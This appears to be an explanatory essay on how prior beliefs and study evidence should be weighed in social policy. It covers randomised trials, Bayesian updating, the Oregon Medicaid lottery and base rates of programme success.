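# Evidence and prior judgement in social policy: when reasoning can stand in for a trial

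## What is the dispute about evidence and prior judgement in social policy?

Governments often have to decide on a social programme before anyone has measured what it does. Suppose a labour minister is considering an untested job coaching programme that would give people who have been out of work for more than a year six months of weekly meetings with an adviser. The minister can pay for a study and wait three years, or decide now based on what the ministry already believes about unemployment, coaching and the people concerned. Statisticians use the word "prior" for what someone believes about an effect, and how firmly, before seeing a given study. People who argue about social policy disagree over how much a prior should count and when it is good enough to act on alone.

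### What it means for a programme to work

Say the minister goes ahead and 1,000 people sign up. A year later, 500 of them have jobs. Some of those people would have found work anyway, so not all 500 jobs are due to the coaching. Its effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the programme. Nobody can observe a counterfactual directly, as the Australian minister Andrew Leigh (2026) notes in *Randomising our way to better policy*, so an evaluator has to find a substitute for it.

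One possible comparison group is 1,000 unemployed people in the same towns who never signed up. Suppose 350 of them found work. Comparing the two groups would suggest that coaching put 150 people into jobs. This is an observational study, meaning that something other than chance formed the groups. But people who volunteer for coaching are probably keener to work, or have fewer troubles at home. If 450 of the volunteers would have found jobs without help, the true effect is 50 jobs. The other 100 are selection bias, the error that arises when people who enter a programme already differ from those who do not. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as age and schooling. Megan Stevenson, in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, a review of trials in criminal justice, doubts that this is enough, because data sets rarely include the reasons, such as motivation,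 why one person enrolled and another did not.

A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning places by lottery. If 2,000 people apply and the ministry draws 1,000 names for coaching, the two groups will have similar numbers of both keen and discouraged applicants, so the people who lost the draw show what would have happened to the winners without coaching. In the example, about 450 of the losers and 500 of the winners find work, and subtracting gives an effect of 5 percentage points. Judith Gueron, who led many of the American welfare trials, counts this simplicity as a strength in *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* (2015), since anyone can follow a subtraction. She adds that the answer is right only if the numbers are large enough and the researchers run the study well, and calls these "two big 'ifs'".

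Many outcomes are harder to compare than jobs, so researchers often report effects in standard deviation (SD) units, where 1 SD is the typical spread of the outcome among people. If weekly earnings among the applicants typically vary by $200 around their average, and coaching raises the average by $20, the effect is 0.1 SD. Readers can then compare a gain in earnings with a gain in reading scores, although the scale does not measure what either gain is worth.

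### Two meanings of "no evidence"

An opponent of the minister may object that there is no evidence that coaching works. As long as nobody has run a study, that is true, but the minister learns almost nothing about coaching from it. It would also be loosely true after a very small trial. Suppose there were 100 people in each group, and 50 of the coached group were in work at the end, against 45 of the other group. The 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) would run from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 19. A trial of that size would miss a real 5-point effect nearly nine times in ten. Evidence of no effect requires a much larger trial. If the ministry put 20,000 people in each group and found a difference of 0.2 points, the interval would run from about −0.8 to 1.2, and the minister could fairly conclude that coaching does little.

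The medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, showed how easily researchers mistake a failure to find an effect for proof that there is none. One team comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins calculated that it needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. It declared the treatments equally effective, though its data were consistent with a difference of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. A more damaging case involved 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five had found a statistically significant benefit, meaning one too large to attribute easily to chance, but the pooled trials showed a 22 per cent reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the inconclusive results for a long delay before doctors recognised the value of the main drug, streptokinase.

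### Four kinds of armchair reasoning

Without a study of the programme, the ministry has to rely on armchair reasoning, which means predicting the programme's effect from theory, calculation, general experience or introspection. The economist Noah Smith, on the blog Noahpinion (2017), used the more critical term "intuitionism" for the belief that one can learn about the world by thinking about how it works, and that evidence only gets in the way. Few people hold so extreme a view. In practice, armchair reasoning mixes at least four activities, which go wrong for different reasons.

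Direct observation means watching what happens to people who get the programme, with no comparison group. This is sometimes enough. Baron (2018), in *A Brief History of Evidence-Based Policy*, lists penicillin, insulin, urban sanitation and the schooling of children as cases in which the effects were so large that people could see them. Baron, a longtime campaigner for trials, thinks that rich countries have already made most improvements of that size, and that nobody can spot a 20 per cent fall in school dropout by looking. *Evidence-based policy mistakes*, a commentary published by Brookings, still defends everyday observation, arguing that gathering clouds are a fair reason to take an umbrella even when the forecast is for sun.

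Simple calculation is different, and does not require a trial. If a household lives $250 a month below the poverty line and the government sends it $300 a month, the household ends up above the line. This assumes that the household's other income does not fall by $50 or more in response.

Reasoning from theory or mechanism starts with a general account of how people or markets behave. A mechanism is the series of steps by which a programme is supposed to produce its effect. In job coaching, for example, better advice might lead to more applications, then more interviews, then more jobs. Setting out these steps helps show how the programme could fall short. Local employers may have no vacancies, or the coached applicants may take jobs that other unemployed people would have got, in which case the participants gain but the town as a whole does not.

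Personal judgement is the overall hunch of someone with experience, who may be unable to say where it comes from. An adviser with twenty years in a job centre probably knows a good deal about who finds work, but it is less clear that they know what caused those people to find it. People can be wrong even about effects on themselves. Leigh (2026), in *The confidence interval*, describes a trial in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 16 experienced software developers 246 real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI assistance on. The developers expected the assistance to cut their time by about a quarter. It made them 19 per cent slower, yet afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, so a survey of them would have got the sign of the effect wrong. Leigh acknowledges that the tools have improved greatly since.

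### How trials came to rank first

Social scientists used random assignment before doctors made it famous. *Experimentation and social interventions* (Oakley, 1998) describes a 1923 handbook for education researchers that explains how to mix up pupils' names and draw half of them to form a group. In the 1930s American researchers began the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a trial of counselling and summer camps for boys at risk of delinquency. According to Baron, the trial found that the programme did sizeable harm to the boys' later lives, and hardly anyone in government noticed.

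The large policy trials came with the American "War on Poverty" of the 1960s. Between 1968 and 1972, researchers in New Jersey tested a negative income tax, under which the government guarantees a payment to people with no earnings and gradually reduces it as they earn more. The experiment grew out of an idea by a graduate student, Heather Ross, and cost at least $5 million at the time (Neuwinger, 2025, *When Did Social Experimentation Turn Into Social Science?*). Three more experiments followed. They found modest falls in employment and earnings, which Baron thinks probably cooled Washington's interest in the policy. In 1971 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, began a trial of health insurance to learn how patients' share of the bill affects their spending and health.

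Meanwhile, government was changing how it judged whether programmes worked. Neuwinger describes how administrators of training schemes used to check whether people earned more after a course than before it. Economists in the civil service objected that earnings might have risen anyway, and by the late 1970s the budget office and the Department of Labor had made it the official standard to compare results with what would have happened without the programme.

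The income and insurance experiments had varied a few financial terms under the researchers' close control. Many people doubted that a lottery could work inside an ordinary programme whose staff believed in helping everyone who walked in. The National Supported Work Demonstration, which offered a year of structured paid work to people who struggled to find jobs, tried it from 1975, and ten local sites accepted random assignment. Gueron gives the share of each group who had a job at some time between the nineteenth and twenty-seventh month after the lottery:

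| Group | Offered the programme | Control group | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mothers on welfare | 49.1% | 40.6% | 8.5 |
| Former addicts | 56.5% | 53.0% | 3.5 |
| Former offenders | 56.5% | 53.3% | 3.2 |
| Young school dropouts | 62.6% | 62.6% | 0.0 |

Compared with their control groups, the mothers gained the most and the dropouts the least, and only the mothers' gain was statistically significant. An official who looked only at the participants would have judged the dropouts the most successful and the mothers the least. The trial does not settle whether the programme helped the former addicts and offenders a little or not at all, a distinction that Altman and Bland later complained doctors were missing.

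By then trials were popular. Oakley cites a bibliography that listed 83 randomised field experiments in 1974 and 245 in 1978. Oakley attributes the later decline in enthusiasm largely to policymakers' dismay at effects near zero and their impatience with waiting for results. Academic economists were also unenthusiastic. Neuwinger describes a group around James Heckman, a future Nobel laureate, who held in the 1980s that good statistical modelling made trials largely unnecessary. Trials continued because the federal government let states depart from national welfare law if they agreed to evaluate their reforms, by trial where feasible. Baron counts more than 85 trials that the US health department funded or made possible in the 1980s and 1990s.

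Formal rankings of evidence followed, modelled on medicine. US regulators had required trials for new drugs since the 1960s, and in the early 1990s a movement for "evidence-based medicine" put trials and summaries of trials above clinical opinion. In 2002 Congress told the education department's new research institute to use trials wherever feasible. The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that reviews research on teaching programmes, began that year, though Sparks (2024), in *What Works Clearinghouse*, records early complaints that it was too slow to publish anything teachers could use. In 2004 the White House budget office named well-conducted trials the strongest method for judging effectiveness. Under President Obama, the ranking began to influence funding. Pearson (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, describes an education fund that offered up to $5 million for a promising idea, up to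 $30 million for one that had passed some early tests, and up to $50 million for one supported by a successful randomised trial.

Stevenson gives another reason for ranking trials first, besides selection bias. Journals prefer striking results, and a researcher with an observational data set can try many analyses until one produces such a result. A trial leaves less room for that. Trials are also expensive, so researchers tend to publish whatever they find.

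Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer won the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for their experiments on global poverty. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences said in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2019* (2019) that their methods "now entirely dominate development economics". Researchers in one network alone, the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), have run more than 1,100 randomised evaluations in more than 90 countries, according to J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations*.

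### The reaction, and four positions

Some of the reaction was to the trials' results. Pearson reports that most of the programmes in the Obama-era schemes had little or no effect when rigorously tested, and critics asked why governments should pay for expensive trials that keep ending that way. Stevenson, who finds the same pattern in more than fifty years of criminal justice trials, concludes that small, self-contained reforms rarely change lives for long, and does not fault the trial method.

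Other critics object to what the ranking leaves out. In *Disagreement about Evidence-Based Policy*, Cowen and Cartwright give the example of a new public transport line, which has no untouched control group because it changes traffic, pollution and access to jobs for a whole district. They worry that a preference for trials draws researchers towards things that are easy to randomise, such as reminder letters and text messages, and away from larger reforms. Education researchers recently made a related complaint in the journal *Science*. They call for less work on small controlled studies and more on how governments can deliver good programmes at scale, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's summary, *Global education research must shift from controlled studies to what works*. Official support has also wavered. The Institute of Education Sciences' *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting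 and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations* (2025) records that a $23.3 million clearinghouse contract was cancelled less than a month after it began.

The dispute has four broad positions, and many people hold more than one of them depending on the programme. Baron would require trials first. Baron told Pearson that because most programmes fail when tested, there is "no alternative" to repeated trials to find the ones that work.

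The economist Bryan Caplan trusts well-founded theory. In *The Myopic Empiricism of the Minimum Wage*, on the blog Bet On It, he grants that a famous study that failed to find job losses from the minimum wage was well done. He still believes the minimum wage causes job losses, partly because he has a strong prior about how buyers respond to prices.

Cowen and Cartwright put more weight on knowledge of the local setting. They think a trial elsewhere is relevant to the minister's decision only if someone knows enough about both places to say that whatever made the programme work there is also present here.

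The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2025), in *Confessions of a former "studies say" guy*, favours acting on the best available guess. He writes that a professor asked about banning smartphones in schools should say the evidence is poor, but a new governor with the same evidence should probably ban them, because leaving things as they are is also a policy choice.

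## How should a prior belief and a study be combined?

Caplan may be stubborn or sensible to keep his view of the minimum wage, depending on how sure he had reason to be before the famous study and how much a study of that kind can reveal. Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory, gives a way to weigh the two against each other.

### Bayes' rule and a worked case

To use the rule, an analyst lists the possible effects of a programme and writes down how likely each one seemed before the study. The analyst multiplies each of these probabilities by how likely the study's result would be if that effect were the true one, then rescales the products so that they add up to 100 per cent. The rescaled figures are the posterior, the belief that results from combining a prior with a study.

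Suppose the labour ministry thinks that 20 in every 100 programmes similar to its job coaching scheme are effective. A good trial might give a positive result for 80 per cent of effective programmes and, by chance, for 5 per cent of ineffective ones. Positive results would then go to 16 of the 20 effective programmes and 4 of the 80 ineffective ones, so a programme with a positive result has an 80 per cent chance of being effective. If the ministry had started from 5 in 100, the chance after the same result would be about 46 per cent.

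Most programmes work to some degree, so a yes-or-no version is too crude. Analysts often describe both the prior and the study with a bell curve (the "normal" distribution), which needs only a centre and a spread. Call the prior's centre m and its spread s. Call the study's estimate y and its standard error e, which is the typical distance by which chance throws such an estimate off. Then:

posterior mean = (m/s² + y/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

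Each number counts in proportion to one divided by its variance, which is the square of its spread. Halving a study's standard error therefore quadruples its weight. The posterior variance is 1 ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²), which is smaller than both the prior's variance and the study's.

Suppose someone expects a programme to have an effect of 0.05 SD, with a standard deviation of 0.10 around that estimate. They are about two-thirds sure that the effect lies between −0.05 and 0.15. A trial then estimates the effect at 0.30, with a standard error of 0.12. Each estimate is weighted by one over its variance, so the prior gets a weight of 1/0.01, or 100, and the trial gets 1/0.0144, or about 69. The person's updated estimate is the weighted average, about 0.15.

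Now suppose that the 0.30 came from an observational study of the same size. Selection bias could have pushed the estimate up or down, and the reader thinks an error of about 0.20 would be typical. Adding the variances for chance error and bias gives 0.0144 + 0.04 = 0.0544, so the study's weight falls to about 18 and the posterior mean drops to 0.09. A larger sample would barely help, because it reduces the chance error but not the bias. Even with millions of people in the study, the posterior mean would reach only 0.10. If the reader knows which way the bias probably runs, as with coaching, where keen people volunteer, they should subtract their best guess at the bias from the estimate before combining it with the prior.

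A third reader is almost certain that the programme does nothing, with a prior mean of 0 and a spread of 0.02. After the randomised trial, this reader estimates the effect at about 0.01.

| Prior mean and spread | Study reporting 0.30 | Share of the distance moved towards 0.30 | Posterior mean | Posterior spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10 | Randomised trial | 41% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.05, 0.10 | Observational study | 16% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
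| 0, 0.02 | Randomised trial | 3% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The sceptic has applied the rule correctly. Any mistake is in the spread of 0.02, which means being almost certain that the effect is between −0.04 and 0.04. Good trials of many very similar programmes or a very well understood mechanism might justify that, but a general feeling that government schemes disappoint does not. So when two people read the same trial differently, they should argue about how firm a prior each of them can justify.

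The trial's result is also evidence about which prior is more credible. The chance of an estimate of 0.30 or more was about 7 in 1,000 under the sceptic's prior and about 55 in 1,000 under the more open-minded reader's. Someone who had found the two priors equally credible should now favour the open-minded one by roughly 4.5 to 1. A firm prior does well when it is right but loses credibility quickly when it is wrong, provided someone checks it against the results.

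A sceptical prior also takes a lot of data to shift. A simple trial of about 280 people gives a standard error of 0.12. Moving the sceptic even halfway to the study's estimate would take a standard error of 0.02, which requires about 10,000 people. A minister who is already convinced might still pay for such a trial to persuade others.

### The prior in an analysis that has none

Many researchers report only the estimate and its confidence interval, without a prior. The statistician Andrew Gelman argued in a blog exchange with Baron and Stuart Buck that this only hides the assumptions. His example is a randomised trial of an early-childhood programme in Jamaica. Gertler and colleagues followed the children into adulthood and found that the programme had raised their earnings by 42 per cent. For simplicity, Gelman supposes a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 82 per cent.

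Someone who takes those figures at face value is in effect using a flat prior, under which every effect, however large, was equally likely before the study. They should then accept an even bet that the true gain is above 42 per cent, and find a gain of 82 per cent as believable as one of 2 per cent. Gelman calls this ridiculous, and doubts that anyone would bet on a repeat of the study producing 42 per cent. He would find it easier to believe a bell-curve prior centred on zero, with a spread of 10 percentage points. With a standard error of about 20 points, the posterior gain is then about 8 per cent, with roughly a one-in-six chance that the programme did nothing or did harm.

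Requiring statistical significance makes this worse. In a trial with a standard error of 20 percentage points, an estimate has to reach about 39 per cent to count as significant. If the true gain were 10 per cent, every significant positive result would be at least 3.9 times the true gain. Researchers and journals that published only significant results would therefore report only exaggerated gains.

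Gelman is not sure that his own prior is right, and mentions an alternative with longer tails, which leaves more room for the occasional extraordinary programme. His normal prior shrinks the estimate for a true breakthrough as severely as the estimate for a fluke. He insists that researchers write their assumption down. He complains that authors now advertise a large estimate and then, when someone questions it, say they have shown only that there is an effect.

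### Can people rig a prior?

In the exchange, Baron worried that researchers are usually too optimistic about earlier evidence, so a formal prior would let them count their optimism as data. He asked what would happen if a "wishful thinker" cited famous preschool experiments to put the likely gain at 30 per cent, and a new study found a gain of 25 per cent.

A wishful prior can make an inconclusive study look conclusive. If the new study has a standard error of 20 points, its interval runs from about −14 to 64 per cent, which is inconclusive. Adding a prior of 30 per cent with a spread of 10 narrows the interval to between about 11 and 47 per cent, so the programme appears to work, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior. Gelman concedes that the wishful thinker would feel confirmed, and says that other researchers must then point out that a proper reading of the preschool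 studies does not support 30 per cent.

A prior is easier to challenge if it is published. Gelman wants a "paper trail" that gives the reasons for each choice in an analysis, including the prior. Anyone could then challenge a line such as "we assumed a gain of 20 per cent, give or take 10". Baron was not convinced that readers would notice a weak prior, since they already miss other weak assumptions. Writing the prior down before the results come in also prevents people from deciding what they expected after they know what happened.

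Researchers can also report the answer under several priors. Buck described a trial of a programme to raise high-school graduation, with 1,000 pupils in each group. Suppose that about 70 per cent of pupils normally graduate and the trial finds a gain of 5 points. A sceptic had expected a gain of 0 and an enthusiast a gain of 10, each with a spread of 3 points. Their conclusions depend on the size of the trial:

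| Pupils in each group | Sceptic's posterior gain (points) | Enthusiast's posterior gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

A rigged prior determines the result of a study with 50 pupils but hardly affects one with 10,000. Readers can tell how much the prior matters if they see the results under the whole range of priors.

The best protection is to base the prior on data, such as results from earlier tests of similar programmes. Buck pointed out that published effects tend to be inflated, so a prior based on them carries the inflation into the next study. Gelman agreed that raw published estimates are a poor basis. The average effect should be reduced to account for selective publication, or should come only from trials whose results would have been published whatever they found.

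Two readers' comments on the exchange raise problems that a written record does not solve. One reader objected that a new approach should not be judged by the failures of older, worse ones. That can justify a wider prior, though most people who launch a programme believe that theirs is different. The other compared priors to the opinions of rival expert witnesses, which a judge has no good way to choose between, and thought priors were often harder to justify than data. This is a fair reason to publish the study's own estimate alongside any posterior, so that readers with different priors can calculate their own posteriors.

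### The Oregon health-insurance lottery

A trial in Oregon shows how much can depend on a prior that nobody wrote down. In 2008 the state had room for some more people in Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, and held a lottery that drew about 30,000 names from a waiting list of almost 90,000. *The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) reports on interviews and health checks with 12,229 lottery winners and losers in the Portland area, about two years after the draw.

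Winning only gave people the right to apply. Many winners did not apply or did not qualify, and some losers got Medicaid by other routes, so winning raised coverage by only 24.1 percentage points. To find the effect of coverage, the researchers in essence divided the gap between winners and losers by 0.241. For example, winners were about 2.2 points less likely to screen positive for depression, which implies a fall of about 9 points among people who got coverage because they won. This assumes that winning affected people only by getting them insured.

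The division also multiplies the chance error by four. The Oregon study was about as precise as a trial of 700 people in which everyone in one group had Medicaid and nobody in the other did.

| Outcome | Control group | Change with Medicaid | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive screen for depression | 30.0% | −9.15 points | −16.70 to −1.60 |
| Medical costs above 30% of income | 5.5% | −4.48 points | −8.26 to −0.69 |
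| Diastolic blood pressure (the lower reading) | 76.0 mm Hg | −0.81 mm Hg | −2.65 to 1.04 |
| Elevated blood pressure | 16.3% | −1.33 points | −7.16 to 4.49 |
| Glycated haemoglobin (average blood sugar) | 5.3% | +0.01 points | −0.09 to 0.11 |

Medicaid reduced depression, almost eliminated ruinous medical bills, and made people about 14 percentage points less likely to borrow money or skip other bills to pay for care. But most of the attention went to the changes in blood pressure and blood sugar, which were not statistically significant. The Daily Beast's *Study: Giving People Government Health Insurance May Not Make Them Any Healthier* called the result a bombshell and reported "no impact on objective measures of health". *Policy-Based Evidence Making* (Cass, 2017) describes it as "an extraordinarily poor result that stunned most experts".

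The experts would have been stunned only if they had expected an effect that the study could have detected. For blood sugar, Baicker and colleagues use clinical trials to calculate the expected effect. Diabetes pills lower glycated haemoglobin by about 1 percentage point in those who take them. Medicaid put an extra 5.4 per cent of people on diabetes medication, so the average across the whole group should fall by about 0.05 points. A fall of that size is well within the interval in the table, which also includes zero and a small rise.

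In *My reply to Jim Manzi*, a post on The Incidental Economist, the health economist Austin Frakt makes a similar calculation for blood pressure. Treatment might lower diastolic pressure by 5 mm Hg, but only in people with high blood pressure, who were at most 16 per cent of the sample. That gives an average fall of 0.8 mm Hg across the whole sample, almost exactly what the study found. Frakt estimates that a study of this precision would have a 14 per cent chance of detecting such a fall, and a 25 per cent chance of detecting the predicted change in blood sugar.

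The match on blood pressure is weak evidence for Frakt's prediction. Frakt reached 0.8 by assuming that everyone with high blood pressure gets effective treatment once insured, but the estimated rise in the use of blood-pressure drugs was under 1 point and not significant. The blood-pressure estimate was also so imprecise that it would have been unsurprising if Medicaid had no effect. By Bayes' rule, the blood-pressure result favours Frakt's prediction over no effect by about 1.4 to 1, and the blood-sugar result favours no effect over the clinical prediction by about 2 to 1. Someone who was undecided before seeing these results should therefore have stayed nearly undecided.

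The study did rule out large benefits. Two of its authors, Baicker and Amy Finkelstein, replied to critics that they could reject an average fall in diastolic pressure of more than 2.7 mm Hg, whereas earlier non-randomised studies of Medicaid had found falls of 6 to 9. Frakt, Aaron Carroll and Sam Richardson answered that the earlier studies had looked only at patients with high blood pressure. Their objection holds for the overall average, but Baicker and Finkelstein could also reject falls of more than 3.2 among people already diagnosed with high blood pressure. Baicker and colleagues could also rule out a cut of more than 20 per cent in the predicted ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Anyone who had expected Medicaid to transform physical health within two years therefore had reason to lower that expectation.

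Smaller benefits that would still matter to patients remained possible. Richardson, Carroll and Frakt, in *More Medicaid study power calculations (our rejected NEJM letter)*, simulated the Medicaid study 10,000 times. If Medicaid had cut the number of people with elevated blood pressure by 30 per cent, the study would have detected the reduction only 39 per cent of the time. It would have needed 36,100 participants to have the conventional 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

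Cass suspects that such objections are one-sided. He describes an "evidence ratchet", in which good results are used to promote a programme and bad ones meet complaints about small samples and short follow-up. Baicker and colleagues had expected low precision and chosen in advance some groups in which effects might be stronger, such as people aged 50 to 64, but they found no significant changes there either. But Frakt admits that he had no specific number in mind before the results, and says the same of Manzi, the commentator he was answering. Without one, supporters could say afterwards that they had expected little, and opponents could say that everyone had expected a lot.

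### Later evidence on coverage and deaths

Since then, much larger studies have looked at whether insurance prevents deaths. Wyse and Meyer, in *Saved by Medicaid*, compared states that expanded Medicaid after 2010 with states that did so later or not at all. NBER's *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (2025) summarises the results for 37.5 million low-income adults. Enrolment rose by 12 percentage points more in the expanding states, and mortality fell by 2.5 per cent relative to the others. If all the benefit went to the new enrollees, their risk of death fell by about 21 per cent (2.5 divided by 0.12). Wyse and Meyer estimate that the expansions saved about 27,400 lives, at a direct budgetary cost of $5.4 million each.

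Even with 37.5 million people, the estimate is not very precise. The interval for the fall in mortality runs from 0.40 to 4.52 per cent, according to Reason (2025), which would mean a fall of anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent for a new enrollee. A reader whose prior had a mean of zero and a spread of 1 percentage point should now expect a fall of about 1.2 per cent, before allowing for bias.

The Oregon trial could easily have missed an effect on mortality of the size that Wyse and Meyer report, so the two results do not conflict. Cato Institute's *Letter to the Editor*, from June 2025, argues that the trial should outweigh their study because it was randomised, and that the trial found no improvement in mortality. Randomisation protects against selection bias, but it does not make an estimate more precise. If 1 in 100 of the roughly 75,000 people in the wider Oregon study would otherwise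 have died during the follow-up, and Medicaid cut that risk by 21 per cent, the 24-point rise in coverage would have reduced deaths among the 30,000 lottery winners from 300 to about 285. Chance alone would typically move the comparison by about 22 deaths, which is more than the 15 that Medicaid would have prevented.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The numbers don't add up in new Medicaid paper* also cites the RAND insurance experiment of the 1970s as a reason for doubt. The experiment is weaker support than it seems because, as Frakt notes, everyone in it had insurance.

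The states chose whether to expand, which is a better reason for caution. Wyse and Meyer limited their freedom by registering an analysis plan in advance, which is rare in observational economics. The Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy objected that they had departed from the plan and called the findings tentative. According to an article in City Journal, the Coalition is right that Wyse and Meyer should have discussed the changes openly, but there is a reasonable case for the changes themselves.

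Other studies reduce the doubt because they have different weaknesses. A 2008 review cautiously concluded that health insurance improves health. Levy and Buchmueller (2025) revisit the question in *The Impact of Health Insurance on Mortality* and now say that the evidence "unequivocally" shows that it does, with the strongest effects on mortality among children and among adults in middle age or older. Conversable Economist (2025) describes some of the designs they cover. In one, the tax authority wrote to a random sample of 3.9 million households that had paid a penalty for being uninsured, and the letters slightly raised coverage. Another compares Californian hospital patients just under 65 with those just over 65, who qualify for Medicare, the federal insurance for older people.

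A bias in the comparison of states does not necessarily affect the comparison of birthdays. In the worked case above, four observational studies with unrelated biases, all reporting 0.30, would together carry about as much weight as the one randomised trial, but far less if they shared the same bias.

The benefits also seem to be large among people who depend on constant treatment, as we would expect from the mechanism. Brown University's *Expanding Medicaid coverage lowered death rates for young adults with kidney failure* (2026) reports substantial declines in one-year death rates after the expansion. *Loss of Subsidized Drug Coverage and Mortality among Medicare Beneficiaries* looks at low-income people who lost help with drug costs after leaving Medicaid. Those who left early had 3.0 more deaths per 1,000 than those who left late, and the gap was 5.6 per 1,000 among the heaviest spenders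 on drugs. Both studies are observational, but general differences between states or people can't as easily explain a pattern that follows medical need.

Some of the estimates are still too large to take at face value. *Health insurance system fragmentation and COVID-19 mortality*, a study of Peru, cites Miller, Johnson and Wherry's reanalysis of the Oregon lottery, which estimated that mortality fell by 71.7 per cent among people aged 55 to 64. Insurance seems very unlikely to prevent seven in ten deaths at that age, so any sensible prior would shrink the estimate heavily.

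Strong priors on both sides have done badly. Cass wrote in 2017 that mortality had risen faster in the states that expanded Medicaid, but this was a raw comparison, and Wyse and Meyer's figures for low-income adults contradict it. He also quotes claims by supporters of the health reform that repealing it would kill 36,000 or 44,000 people a year. Wyse and Meyer estimate that the Medicaid expansions saved 27,400 lives in total up to 2022, fewer than either claim gives for a single year, though repeal would have removed other kinds of coverage too.

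### How policymakers update

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested how closely people who work on development programmes follow Bayes' rule. The 400 participants were government officials, aid-agency staff and researchers, recruited mostly through World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. They assigned probabilities to the possible effects on enrolment of hypothetical programmes of school meals and of cash for poor families, in a place where 90 per cent of children were already enrolled. They then saw two invented study results and assigned probabilities again. The results were on the whole better or worse than participants had expected, and came with a wide confidence interval, a narrow one or none.

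The officials started with higher expectations than the researchers and were surer of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Their optimism was not obviously wrong, since their guesses as a group resembled the results of 36 real studies of cash transfers, which averaged about 4.4 points within the possible range. But individual officials were too certain of their own guesses.

Only 55 per cent of the answers ended up between the person's prior and the new result, as the rule requires. The rest overshot the new result or moved away from it. People also gave more weight to good news than to bad. When Vivalt and Coville allowed for some noise in the answers, people who saw good news moved about 17 percentage points further towards the new result than people who saw bad news. Among the answers that fell strictly between prior and result, the difference was 8 points and could have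 been due to chance.

Participants also treated wide and narrow intervals more alike than they should have, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. In a simulation, someone with both habits who reads six studies ends up expecting a gain of 4.5 points, while a strict follower of the rule would expect 4.1. That person's 95 per cent range is also 31 per cent too narrow. The officials, aid staff and researchers did not differ significantly in either habit, so their different starting beliefs probably come from what they had seen before.

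People did respond to uncertainty when they had to divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Those who saw wide intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. Vivalt and Coville roughly estimate that they would have given 14.5 points less to cash transfers if they had read the intervals correctly.

A follow-up with 877 online workers suggests that a simple change, reporting equivalent sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, helps people value studies more accurately. The workers could bid tokens for study results that would help them win a bonus. Given their priors, the most precise study was worth about 40 tokens and the least precise about 5. They bid 22 and 17 when they saw confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when they saw sample sizes, which was closer but still far off. They also offered more for a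 99 per cent interval than for a 95 per cent interval containing the same information.

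## How often do plausible social programmes work when they are tested?

A minister who wants a well-founded prior for job coaching can start with the base rate, which is the share of similar programmes that have worked when researchers tested them. The base rate also shows how far to trust plausibility. Trials are expensive, and few people would pay for one unless they thought the programme had a good chance of working. If most tested programmes still fail, a programme's plausibility is only weak evidence that it will work.

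### Rossi's iron law

The American sociologist Peter Rossi (1987) gave the most pessimistic well-known answer in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*. His iron law is that, before seeing any evidence, we should expect studies of large social programmes to find no net effect on average. He added a "stainless steel law", that the better the study, the more likely it is to find no effect. He attributed this mainly to selection bias, which better designs remove.

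Rossi called the iron in his laws "somewhat spongy" and listed exceptions. Pensions and Medicare, for instance, had greatly improved the lives of older Americans, and psychotherapy patients did about a third of a standard deviation better than people without therapy. He blamed the failures on misunderstanding the problem, choosing a remedy that did not suit it, or delivering the remedy poorly. Many prison programmes, for example, treated crime as a personality disorder, which does little to explain why crime rates rise and fall.

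In *The "Iron Law of Evaluation" Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) admitted that his original paper had become an embarrassment to him. He had formed a strong impression from reading a great many evaluations but had never counted their results. He now thought that nobody should take the laws seriously as worded, because sound studies had shown some programmes to be effective, though he still believed that most evaluations found little or no effect.

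### Fifty years of criminal justice trials

Stevenson's review of criminal justice draws on a 2006 survey by the criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh. The survey covered trials from the previous fifty years that were in English, had at least 100 participants and measured offending. It found 122, on programmes that included counselling, boot camps, job training, intensive probation and extra policing of high-crime areas. Stevenson reports that 29 of them (24 per cent) found a statistically significant benefit, and that the results of 77 (63 per cent) favoured the programme.

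Stevenson describes the second figure as only a little better than a coin flip. But if none of the programmes had any effect and the trials were analysed honestly, only about 3 of the 122 should have shown a significant benefit by chance. In fact 29 did, so some of the programmes probably worked.

Any estimate of how many programmes worked depends on the trials' statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a real effect. If each programme either works or does nothing, and the trials had the conventional 80 per cent power, 29 successes would imply that about 27 per cent of the programmes worked. With 40 per cent power, the figure would be about 57 per cent. Stevenson accepts that many of the trials were probably too small, but replies that even with 40 per cent power, at least 40 per cent of the trials should have succeeded if the programmes generally worked. This is a good argument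 against the view that nearly everything works, but it does not establish that three-quarters of programmes fail.

The replications are more discouraging. In a Minneapolis trial, a random draw decided whether police answering domestic violence calls arrested the suspect at once or gave advice and made the suspect leave. Arrest led to substantially fewer repeat incidents over six months. Rossi listed the trial among his exceptions, and campaigners used it to support mandatory arrest laws across the United States. The National Institute of Justice then paid for six more trials, and only one found a significant benefit.

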